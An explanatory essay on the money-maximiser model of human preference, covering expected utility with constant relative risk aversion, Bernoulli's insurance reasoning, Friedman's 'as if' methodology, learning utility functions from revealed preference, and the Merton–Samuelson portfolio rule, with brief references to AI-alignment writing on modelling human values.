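# The money-maximiser model of human preference: why economists adopt it and what its structure assumes

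## What it means to model a person as a maximiser of money

The money-maximiser model is a simple way to predict what people will do. It assumes that a person has a single aim, to have more money, and that each extra unit of money matters a little less to them than the one before. Faced with a choice, the person takes the option that gives them the most value on this scale, averaged over the possible outcomes. "Money" here means spending power, measured as wealth, income or total spending depending on the problem. Economists use the model, or close relatives of it, to study insurance, saving and investment.

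Suppose a household has 400,000, of which 300,000 is its house. There is a one in 500 chance that fire destroys the house this year, and an insurer offers full cover for 900. Fire costs the household 600 a year on average, so buying the policy loses it an average of 300, which the insurer expects to keep. The model still predicts that the household buys the policy, because money matters more to the household when it has less. The premium would be taken from wealth of 400,000, where money matters least, whereas a fire would reduce that wealth to 100,000, and the last of the money lost would matter far more than the first. If the value of money follows a logarithm, a common choice of curve, the household will pay up to about 1,107 for the policy.

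Suppose a second owner has 4,000,000 and the same house, risk and insurer. After a fire, this owner would still have 3,700,000, and money would matter to them only slightly more than before. By the same calculation, they would pay at most about 624 for cover, so the model predicts that they would refuse the insurer's offer. Whether rich households actually go without cover is a separate question. Neither calculation includes how the owners feel about their house or about fire.

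### Expected utility and curvature

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Without insurance, the first household's expected utility is 0.998 × u(400,000) + 0.002 × u(100,000). With insurance, the outcome is certain, so the expected utility is u(399,100). The model predicts that the household will choose the option with the higher expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the predicted choice, so the numbers have no natural zero or unit.

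The prediction depends on u being concave, meaning that its slope falls as wealth grows. Equivalently, a straight line joining any two points on the curve lies below the curve. The expected utility of a gamble between two sums lies on the line, while the utility of getting the average sum for certain lies above it on the curve, so the person prefers the certain sum and is averse to risk. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on decision theory, defines a concave agent by this reduced appetite for variance. By contrast, a convex agent wants further resources more as it acquires them. A society of convex agents would willingly pool all its money and give it to one member picked at random. Humans mostly refuse such gambles, although they do buy lottery tickets, an exception noted in the essay.

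Economists usually write the curve as

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where w is wealth and γ (gamma) is a number, zero or more, that sets how strongly the curve bends. The slope of this function is w^(−γ), so doubling someone's wealth divides the value of a further unit by 2^γ. At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but this is only an artefact of how it is written. Subtract the constant 1/(1−γ), which affects no choice, and what remains approaches the natural logarithm of w as γ approaches 1. The logarithm therefore fills the gap.

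The general measure of curvature is relative risk aversion, −w·u″(w)/u′(w), which Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed in the 1960s. It is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of money falls when wealth rises by one per cent. For the family of curves above, it equals γ at every level of wealth. This assumption is convenient but strong, because it implies that a person with ten times the money treats a bet ten times the size in the same way.

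Someone with 100,000 and logarithmic utility must bet 10,000 on the toss of a fair coin. Winning would raise their utility by 0.0953 and losing would lower it by 0.1054, so the bet lowers their expected utility even though their expected wealth stays the same. The certain sum with the same utility as the bet is the square root of 110,000 × 90,000, or about 99,499, so the bet is as bad for them as losing about 501 outright. For modest stakes, this loss is approximately half of γ times the variance of the bet divided by wealth, which gives 500 here because γ is 1 for logarithmic utility.

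The choice of γ matters a good deal, and it matters most when the possible loss is large:

| γ | Value of a further unit at 200,000, relative to 100,000 | Cost of the coin toss to someone with 100,000 | Most the 400,000 household would pay for cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 501 | 1,107 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1,000 | 2,386 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1,491 | 5,868 |

When γ is zero, the curve is a straight line, so the person cares only about the average sum and would turn down the policy at 900. As γ rises, the cost of the coin toss increases in almost equal steps. The highest premium the person would accept increases much faster, because a fire would reduce their wealth to the steep part of the curve, while losing a bet of a tenth of their wealth would not.

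### Where the idea comes from

The logarithm is also where the idea started. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on a puzzle that his cousin Nicolaus had posed. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average payout, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. His answer was that people weigh the usefulness of a gain and not its size, and that the usefulness of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has. That assumption yields the logarithm. By Bernoulli's reckoning, the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns a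 hundred, and about six to someone who owns a thousand. (Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had proposed a square root ten years earlier, which in the modern notation is γ = 1/2.)

Bernoulli also applied the method to insurance. A Petersburg merchant is shipping goods from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 roubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 roubles against an average loss of 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should insure if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 roubles, and otherwise carry the risk himself. The reasoning is the same as in the example of the two households. Bernoulli used it to advise what a sensible merchant should do, whereas economists now more often use it to predict what a merchant will do.

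Daniel Bernoulli knew there were exceptions to his rule that the same gain matters less to a richer person. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value a gain of 2,000 more highly than a poorer man who is already free, because the money would free the prisoner.

### Three claims in one phrase

The prisoner is a good test of what the model is supposed to be about, because "people maximise money" can mean at least three things:

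1. The as-if claim: an observer can predict people's choices by treating them as if they maximised a concave function of money.
2. The stand-in claim: people want money for what it buys, and the function summarises how good a life, or how much of what they want, a given sum can get them.
3. The terminal claim: money is what people value. It is an end (a terminal value) and not only a means to other things (an instrumental value).

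The as-if claim is only about behaviour. Suppose the household in the first example insures its house only because the mortgage lender requires it. The prediction was right, but the declining value of additional money had nothing to do with the decision. This need not trouble someone who holds only the as-if claim, at least until the household pays off the mortgage and the two explanations begin to predict different things. Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions in economics applies to models used in this way. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, an essay about training language models, takes the same approach when it borrows the economist Gary Becker's "rational offender", who breaks the law when the expected gain outweighs the expected punishment. The essay treats the analogy as operational, not psychological. A language model need not deliberate like Becker's criminal for the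 comparison to be useful, so long as rewards and penalties in training change its behaviour.

The stand-in claim goes further by offering a reason why the curve exists and why it bends. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines the utility of a quantity of resources as how good an outcome the agent could attain with it. On this account, concavity needs no special psychology. People first do the best things they can afford, and once those are done, further money goes on lesser things. (Economists have a formal version, called indirect utility, which depends on prices as well as the sum of money.) But the account also gives reasons to doubt that the curve bends the same way everywhere. Bernoulli's prisoner has one very good purchase just out of reach, and below its price his curve may well bend upward. The essay suggests that human utility in resources is convex at first, then concave,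 and finally close to a straight line for the very rich, who have largely dealt with their own surroundings and spend further money on the world outside them. It presents that last part as a guess, but the stand-in claim gives some reason to make guesses of this kind, and γ alone gives none.

Hardly anyone defends the terminal claim as a general truth about people. Two lives could be alike in every meal, friendship, worry and bequest, except that one includes a larger balance in an account that nobody ever draws on. The terminal claim implies that the life with the larger balance is better for the person living it, while the stand-in claim implies that the two are equally good. Similarly, once the household is fully insured, it loses no money in a fire, so a person who valued only money would see no point in buying a smoke alarm.

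Most disputes about the model come from confusing these claims. A critic observes that people care about their children and friends, and concludes that the model is worthless. This observation refutes the terminal claim but barely affects the as-if claim, since parents might still buy insurance as the formula predicts. A defender makes the opposite mistake, inferring what is good for people from the model's success in predicting what they buy. Evidence about purchases supports the as-if claim. It also gives some support to the stand-in claim, although the household with the strict mortgage lender shows that a prediction can be correct for the wrong reason. It gives almost no support to the terminal claim, because a person who wants money for the sake of other things and a person who wants it for itself will usually make the same purchases.

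### The intentional stance

People predicted things by ascribing aims to them long before economics existed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. The physical stance predicts an object from what it is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance predicts it from what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

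The money-maximiser model is a greatly simplified version of this procedure. It assumes that the person wants only money, valued along a utility curve of known curvature, and that their beliefs are a list of outcomes with probabilities, usually the correct ones. It also assumes that the person does the averaging without mistakes. People ordinarily draw on much more when they use the intentional stance. A neighbour who knows the household, for example, would consider its history, its quarrels and its plans for the spare room.

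Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. This seems to make the three claims hard to keep apart, since enough successful predictions would turn the as-if claim into the terminal one. But other ascriptions predict the same choices and more. A desire to go on living safely in its own home predicts the household's insurance policy. It also predicts the smoke alarm, which a desire for money cannot explain. So even on Dennett's view, what the household wants depends on which account predicts best over the widest range of situations, and an account that mentions only money will usually predict less well.

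In *Humans aren't agents*, Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), uses a thermostat to illustrate the limits of explaining behaviour by wants. The thermostat turns on the furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. It is natural to describe it as wanting the house to be at that temperature, and in an ordinary house this description predicts its behaviour well. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to clear them, and behaves as though it only ever wanted the downstairs to be warm. An observer can revise the description to fit the new case, but each revision makes it more like a wiring diagram and less like an account of a want. For Steiner, the original description was a useful model applied outside its domain of validity, the range of situations in which its predictions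 hold. He takes much the same view of the values that people ascribe to one another.

### How the model differs from homo economicus

The money-maximiser is easily confused with homo economicus, the "economic man" of textbooks and their critics. The confusion has a long history. In an 1836 essay, John Stuart Mill described political economy as the study of man solely as a being who desires to possess wealth and can judge the best means of getting it, which is very nearly the money-maximiser. He added that no political economist was ever so absurd as to suppose that people are really like this. In the terms used above, he accepted something like the as-if claim and rejected the terminal one.

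Homo economicus now usually means someone with consistent preferences, which may be for anything, not only money. A woman who turns down a job paying 20,000 more to stay near her sick father is not irrational by this standard, because she prefers being near him to having the extra money. The money-maximiser model would wrongly predict that she takes the job.

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is one of the field's founding books and contains both the general maximiser of utility and the narrower maximiser of money. Its axioms concern choices between gambles over outcomes of any kind, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them behaves as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. But as D. Glenn Butner points out in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, when von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed economic life, they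 assumed that everyone taking part in the economy aimed to gain money. The axioms did not require this assumption, but it made the games easier to write down because each player's result became a single sum.

Some criticisms apply to homo economicus in general, and others mainly to simpler models such as the money-maximiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption, which it finds throughout work on AI alignment, that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality consists in satisfying them as far as possible. This objection applies to homo economicus whatever his tastes, and so to the money-maximiser as a special case. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises simple utility functions in particular. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an observer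 can infer one value from another as well as from behaviour, and that the widespread use of simple functions has hidden this structure. A model of the woman as homo economicus can include her concern for her father, from which an observer might guess that she would also want to be free on the day of his operation, but a utility function of her wealth alone provides no basis for that guess.

Different evidence also counts against each model. No single choice can refute homo economicus, because some preference would always explain it. A critic has to find inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The money-maximiser model can fail on a single choice, as it does with the woman and her job. But it lets us start predicting her decision from two salaries and a guess at γ, whereas with homo economicus we would first have to find out what she prefers.

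## Predicting people without learning their preferences

A particular person's preferences are hard to find out. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls this a fundamental problem for the study of markets, because tastes are intractable yet, together with expectations, determine what people choose. The money-maximiser model deals with the problem by assuming that everyone wants more money. The only thing left to learn about a person's preferences is then the curvature γ, and economists often assume the same γ for a whole population. The modeller still has to know how much money the person has and what their options are, but these facts about the person's circumstances are usually much easier to find out than what the person wants.

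An observer can predict people's choices without learning their preferences because money serves almost any end. Suppose four people are each selling the same model of used car. One wants the money for a boat, another for her son's school fees, a third for his church and the fourth for alcohol. Two equally convenient dealers offer 6,000 and 6,500. All four sellers will take the 6,500, and the observer can predict this without knowing how they plan to spend it. The observer doesn't need γ either, because 6,500 has higher utility than 6,000 on any curve that rises with money.

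The prediction depends on the two offers differing only in money. If the lower offer came from the minister of his church, the third seller might well accept it. The sellers may also choose differently when there is risk. Suppose the second dealer offers to toss a coin, paying 5,000 or 8,200, and the boat costs 8,000. The first seller now has a reason to gamble that the others lack, much as Bernoulli's prisoner did. People with different ends therefore make the same choices between guaranteed sums, if nothing else is at stake, but only roughly similar choices between gambles. A rough similarity may be enough to predict a crowd, since one seller's loyalty to his minister hardly affects the average price of used cars.

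### How much there is to learn

Compare this with a fairly simple model of what someone wants from a shop. If x₁ to xₙ are the quantities of n goods, a quadratic utility function is

u(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + ½ Σ Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, with bᵢⱼ = bⱼᵢ

Each aᵢ is the value of the first small amount of a good to someone who has nothing else. Each bᵢᵢ sets how quickly additional amounts of that good lose value as the person gets more of it. The remaining terms describe how goods affect each other. For example, having milk in the house makes coffee more worth buying, while having tea makes it less so. With n goods, there are n values of aᵢ and n(n+1)/2 other parameters, for a total of 65 with 10 goods and 5,150 with 100 goods, compared with one for the money-maximiser.

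The modeller can choose one of the 5,150 freely, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but has to find the other 5,149. If a household buys some of every good, a single shopping trip at known prices supplies at most 99 equations, so the modeller needs at least 53 trips. That is about a year of weekly shopping, during which prices have to keep changing and the household's tastes have to stay the same. The modeller has to repeat this for each household.

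The comparison somewhat overstates the money-maximiser model's advantage. The 5,149 numbers would predict how much milk the household buys, which γ can't predict at all. The model needs fewer numbers partly because it predicts less, so it is most useful to people whose questions are about sums of money, such as insurers and lenders.

### What purchases can reveal

Without a formula for utility, the assumptions that people want more of each good and that their utility is concave are too weak to support predictions.

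A shopper's purchases can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose that on Monday tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2, and a shopper spends 4 on two packets of coffee. On Tuesday tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and she spends 4 on two packets of tea. On each day she could have bought what she chose on the other day for half the money. If she always prefers more tea and coffee to less, no fixed preference explains both purchases.

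In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem about records that contain no such contradiction, including contradictions that run through a longer chain of purchases. Any finite record of this kind fits a utility function that is rising, concave and made of flat pieces. To build it, we give each purchase k a utility level Uₖ and a positive number λₖ, the value of a unit of money on that occasion, so that for every pair of purchases

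Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ)

Here pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ) is how much more basket j would have cost than basket k at the prices of purchase k. Afriat showed that suitable numbers exist whenever the record is consistent. The utility of any other basket x is then the lowest value of Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(x − xₖ) across all purchases k.

The theorem helps to explain past purchases but also shows why new ones are hard to predict. If any rising utility function fits the record, a concave one does too, so assuming concavity rules out nothing. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018), which first appeared in 2012, concluded that learning from the class of concave functions is as hopeless as learning from the class of all utility functions. It also noted that functions built using the theorem are as long as the record itself and so tend to overfit, fitting past purchases but predicting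 new ones poorly.

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved that a shopper's past purchases may not be enough to predict the next one. As Zadimoghaddam and Roth report the result, the class of rising concave utility functions has infinite "fat-shattering dimension". Roughly, this means that we can find sets of shopping occasions, as large as we like, for which every combination of high and low answers fits some function in the class. No learning method, however much computing power it uses, can then guarantee useful predictions from a finite record for every possible pattern of prices and budgets. This is a worst-case result, and an actual shopper may be quite easy to predict. Beigman and Vohra showed that a finite record is enough if the utility functions also satisfy a condition that limits jumps.

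Learning becomes possible when the modeller assumes more about the form of the function. The simplest case is a linear utility, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed amount. A shopper with this utility buys whichever good gives the most value per unit of price, then the next best, until the budget runs out. Each basket therefore reveals something about the relative value of the goods in it and the goods left on the shelf. With enough baskets, the modeller can predict nearly all new ones without ever learning the values exactly. The number of baskets in Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method grows roughly with the square of the number of goods. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to something proportional to the number of goods, and proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. They found similar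 results for other standard forms:

| What the modeller assumes | Meaning | Purchases needed for d goods and error rate ε |
|---|---|---|
| Rising and concave only | More is better, at a falling rate | No finite number is enough |
| Linear | Each unit of a good adds a fixed amount | Proportional to d/ε |
| Separate curves of up to κ straight segments, of known length | Each good has its own falling value | At most proportional to κd/ε |
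| Constant elasticity of substitution, of known degree | Goods replace each other to a known extent | At most proportional to d/ε |
| Leontief | Goods are useful only in fixed proportions | A constant number |

The figures ignore logarithmic factors. For 100 goods and an error rate of 5 per cent, d/ε is 2,000, and the actual number is some fixed multiple of that. The Leontief case is easy because someone who uses goods only in fixed proportions buys them in those proportions, so a single basket shows the whole preference.

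These learning results make a good case for strong assumptions, and the money-maximiser model is about as strong as an assumption can get. But the results take the form of the utility function as given. Someone who fits a linear utility to sales of left and right shoes will predict that, as soon as left shoes become cheaper, a customer will have several left shoes and no right ones. So a modeller needs a reason to think money is a good simplification for the problem, and the model's defenders have offered quite different reasons.

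### Motives, prices and tastes

John Stuart Mill modelled people as wealth-seekers because he thought that the desire for wealth is a real cause of what they do, and that a science should study causes one at a time. In an 1836 essay on method, later included in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, he compared this approach to astronomy. Astronomers had to know separately the force that pulls a planet inward and the force that carries it along before they could explain its orbit. Mill also included two other motives, dislike of work and desire for expensive pleasures now, because he thought they always accompany the pursuit of wealth and slow it down. He restricted the method to parts of life where wealth is the main and acknowledged aim. There, he argued, treating the main aim as the only one comes nearer to the truth than any equally simple assumption. The economist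 then corrects the result for other motives.

Mill explains where a modeller can use the wealth-seeker and how to correct its predictions when they are wrong. But the correction requires learning about people's other motives, so the model saves less work as those motives become more important. His analogy with forces also assumes that each motive keeps its strength when another is present, which isn't always true. If we offer a friend a small sum to help us move house, he may become less willing to come, because the offer has turned a favour into a badly paid job.

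In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same from one person to another. When two people behave differently, an economist should therefore look for a difference in the prices they face or the income they have. Suppose one neighbour drives to work and the other takes the bus. Saying that the second neighbour likes buses explains very little, since the only evidence is that he takes them. If we instead explain the difference by the first neighbour's free parking and higher hourly wage, we can predict what she might do if her employer started charging for the space. Stigler and Becker didn't think that money is all people want, but they shared the money-maximiser model's aim of explaining behaviour without investigating individual tastes.

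Stigler and Becker also applied the idea to cases that look like changes of taste. Someone who listens to a lot of music often comes to love it more. They argue that the listener has built up a skill that makes each hour of music more enjoyable, while the underlying taste for enjoyment has stayed the same. The critic Gene Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that they have merely defined changes of taste out of existence. This goes too far as an objection to their whole programme, because economists can look up parking charges and wages. But it is a good objection in the case of music, where the modeller has to infer a listener's skill from how the person listens, which is hardly easier than learning the taste.

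### Friedman's "as if"

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman answered the old complaint that economics assumes people are selfish and money-grubbing. He argued that a theory should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions, so the motives it assumes don't have to be real. For example, leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given where the others are. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they are generally denser on the south side, and that the difference shrinks or disappears if something shades that side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with formulas. Friedman argued that firms, too, behave under many conditions as if they knew their costs and their customers' demand, and chose whatever maximised their expected returns.

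The billiard player is a weaker analogy for households than for firms. We expect the formulas to predict his shots because someone who missed most of them wouldn't be an expert. Friedman argued similarly that firms that stray too far from maximising returns tend to go out of business. Nothing comparable happens to a household that turns down money. The woman who refuses a better-paid job to stay near her sick father will be poorer, but she goes on making choices that the modeller still has to predict.

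Friedman argued that we can't discover where a theory works by inspecting its assumptions. We have to test it, and he counted the list of circumstances in which it works as part of the theory. For example, the formula s = ½gt² gives the distance s that an object falls in a time t, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula is exact in a vacuum, works well for a ball dropped from a roof, and works very badly for a feather. If someone drops the ball from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, then by the formula it passes 20,000 feet after 25 seconds, travelling at 800 feet per second. The real ball takes noticeably longer, because air resistance increases with speed. Yet the air is thinner at that height than at street level, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth in the case where the prediction is worse.

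This limits what the "as if" argument can support. If the money-maximiser model has correctly predicted which homeowners buy fire insurance, that is a reason to trust it about other homeowners and similar policies, but a much weaker reason to trust it about the jobs they will take. Economists also have difficulty judging in advance which cases are similar, because they have no theory of households comparable in quality to physicists' theory of air resistance, which predicts that a feather will fall differently from a ball.

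### When conditions change

Critics of Friedman think this is why assumptions matter. Suppose an insurer has used the money-maximiser model to forecast sales of fire cover successfully for twenty years, and most of its customers, like the household with the strict mortgage lender, buy cover because their lenders require it. Then a new law forbids lenders to require insurance. The model's past success is now little guide to future sales, and the insurer could have known this only by asking why people were buying the policies. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared this to choosing a used car. A test drive is good evidence of how the car runs on that road today, but a buyer who means to keep the car should also look under the bonnet.

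Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, give a related reason why economists value explanations. Machine-learning methods often predict better than economic theory within the data they learn from, but what they learn is hard to apply to a very different setting. Suppose an economist finds that utility maximisation explains how people choose groceries. Concluding that it also explains how they choose careers takes a leap of faith. The leap is smaller for someone who understands that the explanation depends on people having consistent preferences, because they can then ask whether people choosing careers are likely to have them.

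Friedman's defenders can reply that a more realistic model may predict no better when circumstances change. The 5,149 numbers from a year of shopping describe a household at last year's prices, and some of them may be wrong as soon as the household has a baby. Gilboa and colleagues themselves doubt that behavioural economics, which adds psychological findings to the standard models, clearly predicts better than the classical assumptions. One reason they give is that a theory flexible enough to fit more kinds of behaviour rules out fewer of them. Friedman also thought that a more accurate theory has to justify the extra resources needed to use it. These are good replies to anyone who wants realism for its own sake, but the insurer needed only one fact about mortgage lenders, not a complete psychology of its customers.

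In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson defends simple models against criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "opaque agents", little black boxes that Hanson assumed to be similar to humans, and that the important changes would come once someone opened the boxes and altered the designs inside. Hanson replied that any workable model has to leave out almost everything and assume things that are false, so we should ask which omissions and false assumptions would mislead us most in the case at hand. He found it odd to hear that economic models are too human, because people usually complain of the opposite. Unless they have a reason to do otherwise, economists assume that people are identical, selfish, immortal, never mistaken and indifferent to risk. Indifference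 to risk sets γ, the only number the money-maximiser model would otherwise have to learn, to zero. To a first approximation, Hanson wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

Hanson's question is the right one for the insurer because it directs attention to the lenders, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky. Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias lists several ways in which AIs might differ from people, such as copying themselves or buying and selling parts of their minds, and suggests adding such features to the models. Yudkowsky worried about changes that nobody would think to add. We have to know something about the contents of a black box before we can know that they don't matter for a given question.

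The meaning of "as if" also matters, and Friedman's examples use it in two senses. The formula for the falling ball isolates a real cause, gravity, and leaves out another, the air. The hypothesis about leaves describes a cause that doesn't exist. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that the essay mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients, from which readers can assemble several different positions. Paul Hoyningen-Huene is more sympathetic. He traces Friedman's praise of unrealistic assumptions to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately one-sided pictures of a phenomenon, and thinks much of it makes sense in that light. For a modeller, an assumption that isolates a real cause is more useful. People do want money, so when a prediction fails we can ask what else they wanted, as Mill advised. If the desire for money were as fictional as the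 leaf's desire for sunlight, we wouldn't know where to look for what the model had left out.

### Predictions and ways of reasoning

Economists often keep using a model after its predictions have failed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the second should accept any positive offer, so the first should keep nearly everything. In experiments, people often don't behave like this. These results refute the model if it is read as a general rule about people. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that economists often treat a model instead as a "theoretical case", to be considered alongside real cases. Experiments can't refute a model used this way, because it isn't meant to cover every situation. An economist considering an ultimatum game played for millions of dollars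 would ask whether it is more like the theoretical analysis or more like the experiments.

*Economics*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018), describes how a theory can be useful for exposing bad arguments even when it can't predict. In the paper, a theory predicts an outcome only if the outcome follows under every plausible way of modelling the situation. Theory doesn't predict the outcome of the ultimatum game in this sense, because we can plausibly model the players as caring about money alone or about fairness and pride as well. But if a government estimates the revenue from a planned tax on some good by multiplying the tax by the quantity people buy now, an economist can object that people will probably buy less when the price goes up. The economist doesn't need to forecast the revenue or know why people buy the good. The objection only requires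 that some buyers would rather keep their money, so the money-maximiser model is useful here without anyone learning even γ.

Both readings make the model harder to refute, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that such an account can look like an apology for a science that doesn't meet the standards of other sciences. They also make the model less useful to someone who needs a numerical estimate. The government will eventually have to estimate the revenue, which requires finding out how strongly buyers respond to the price.

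## Working out a person's plan cheaply

To predict what someone will do from what they want, an observer has to work out which plan serves their goal best. Both players in a game of chess want to win, but an observer who knows only this has to find the best move to predict the next one, which is as hard as playing well. If the goal is to maximise a concave utility function of money, the calculation is sometimes easy enough to do by hand.

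### One number for the whole situation

A plan for many years has to include an action for every situation that might arise. The standard method for finding one, dynamic programming, starts with the final year. The observer finds the best action in every situation the person could be in that year and notes how much utility it gives. In the year before, the best action is the one with the highest sum of utility that year and average noted utility the next. The observer repeats this step for each earlier year, back to the present.

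The time needed to work out a person's plan depends mostly on the number of possible situations. If only wealth matters, and the observer rounds it to one of 100 levels, there are 100 situations in each year. Now suppose the person also cares about their health, their marriage, their standing at work and their skill at the piano, and the observer rounds each of these to 100 levels as well. Any level of one can occur with any level of the others, so there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, situations in each year. A computer that handles a million situations a second needs a ten-thousandth of a second for each year of the plan if only wealth matters, and almost three hours with all five variables. A sixth variable raises this to more than eleven days. There are better methods than a plain grid, but extra variables usually still add computing time.

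If γ is the same at every level of wealth, the observer may not even need the 100 levels. An investor with twice the wealth can follow the same plan at twice the scale, which multiplies the utility of every outcome by 2^(1−γ) (or, with logarithmic utility, adds the same amount to each). The same plan is therefore best for both investors, and the observer has to find it only once.

### Why concavity shortens the search

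Suppose an investor divides her savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and the observer wants to find the fraction in the fund that maximises her expected utility. If expected utility could rise and fall several times as that fraction increases from 0 to 100 per cent, the observer would have to check the whole range, since one peak might be lower than another.

Concavity rules this out. Suppose the fraction x is better than its neighbours, but some distant fraction y is better still. Between x and y, a concave curve lies on or above the straight line joining its two endpoints, and this line rises from x to y because y is better. The fractions right beside x, on the side towards y, would then also be better than x, which contradicts the first assumption, so a local optimum must also be a global one.

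For any given return on the fund, the investor's final wealth changes in proportion to the fraction. Her expected utility is therefore concave in the fraction, because an average of concave functions is concave. The observer only has to find where the slope is zero, which economists call the first-order condition. Without a formula, the observer can repeatedly halve the range by checking the slope at its midpoint. If expected utility is still rising at 50 per cent, the best fraction is higher, and seven such checks locate it to within one percentage point.

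The argument also requires the set of options to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two available options is available too. The investor's options meet this condition, because the investor can hold 40 per cent in the fund, 60 per cent, or anything in between. The condition fails when a household is deciding whether to buy a car, because it can't buy half of one.

### The Merton–Samuelson rule

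The investor's first-order condition has a short solution. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived it for someone who can trade at every instant, and Paul Samuelson treated separate periods in a companion paper. A rough derivation needs only the fact that a risk is about as bad for a person as a certain loss of half of γ times its variance, with the risk and the loss both measured as proportions of wealth.

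Let r be the return on the safe account, μ the expected return on the fund, and σ the fund's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its yearly return. An investor with a fraction s in the fund earns r + s(μ − r) on average, with variance s²σ². After subtracting the cost of the risk, this is as good for her as a certain return of

r + s(μ − r) − ½γs²σ²

The slope of this expression with respect to s is μ − r − γσ²s. Setting it to zero gives

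s = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

If the fund is expected to return 5 percentage points more than the account, its volatility is 18 per cent and γ is 3, then s is 0.05 / (3 × 0.0324), or about 51 per cent. It would be 31 per cent with γ at 5, and 154 per cent with γ at 1, in which case the investor would borrow money to put in the fund. The formula is exact for someone who trades continuously and approximate for someone who trades once a period. Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a teaching note from Johns Hopkins University, finds that the approximation error is small.

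The rule does not include wealth or age. An investor with savings of 400,000 and a γ of 3 puts about 206,000 in the fund, whether she has ten years left or forty. If the fund then loses a fifth of its value, the rule predicts that she will buy about 20,000 more of it, to bring it back to 51 per cent of her savings. Merton also worked out how fast such people should spend. Someone with logarithmic utility who cares equally about every year and does not want to leave money behind spends at a yearly rate of one-twentieth of their wealth when they have twenty years to live. This rate does not depend on the fund's return.

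These answers are simple because they rest on strong assumptions. One is that γ stays constant as wealth changes. Another is that returns are independent, so a crash makes neither a recovery nor a further fall more likely. If prices tended to recover after a crash, the investor should buy more than 20,000. The rule also assumes that she has no wages, so it suits retired people better than most others, though it leaves out the risk of large medical bills.

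Perfectly safe wages are easy to add, because someone who can borrow freely can treat them as a lump sum. A woman with 400,000 in savings and future wages worth 600,000 today should invest as if she had a million, which means putting 514,000 in the fund, more than all her savings. Later, when she has 900,000 saved and only 100,000 of wages to come, the same 514,000 is 57 per cent of her savings. With wages included, the fraction of her savings to invest falls with age, but the observer can still calculate it in one line of arithmetic.

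A few other curves also have exact solutions. If a person's aversion to a bet of a fixed size stays the same however rich they become, they keep a constant sum in the fund, not a constant fraction. Merton thought this less plausible as a description of behaviour. Merton (1971) later gave explicit solutions for a wider family of curves that includes both cases.

### Where the difficulty comes back

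When wages are uncertain, the problem no longer has a simple solution, and Econ-ARK advises solving it numerically. The main reason is that rich and poor are no longer scaled copies of each other. Someone with twice the savings and the same job can more easily survive a year without work. A limit on borrowing makes the problem harder, because people with little saved have to prepare for a bad year without being able to borrow. Merton's 1969 paper ends with a warning that even a slightly more general model may be quite difficult to compute.

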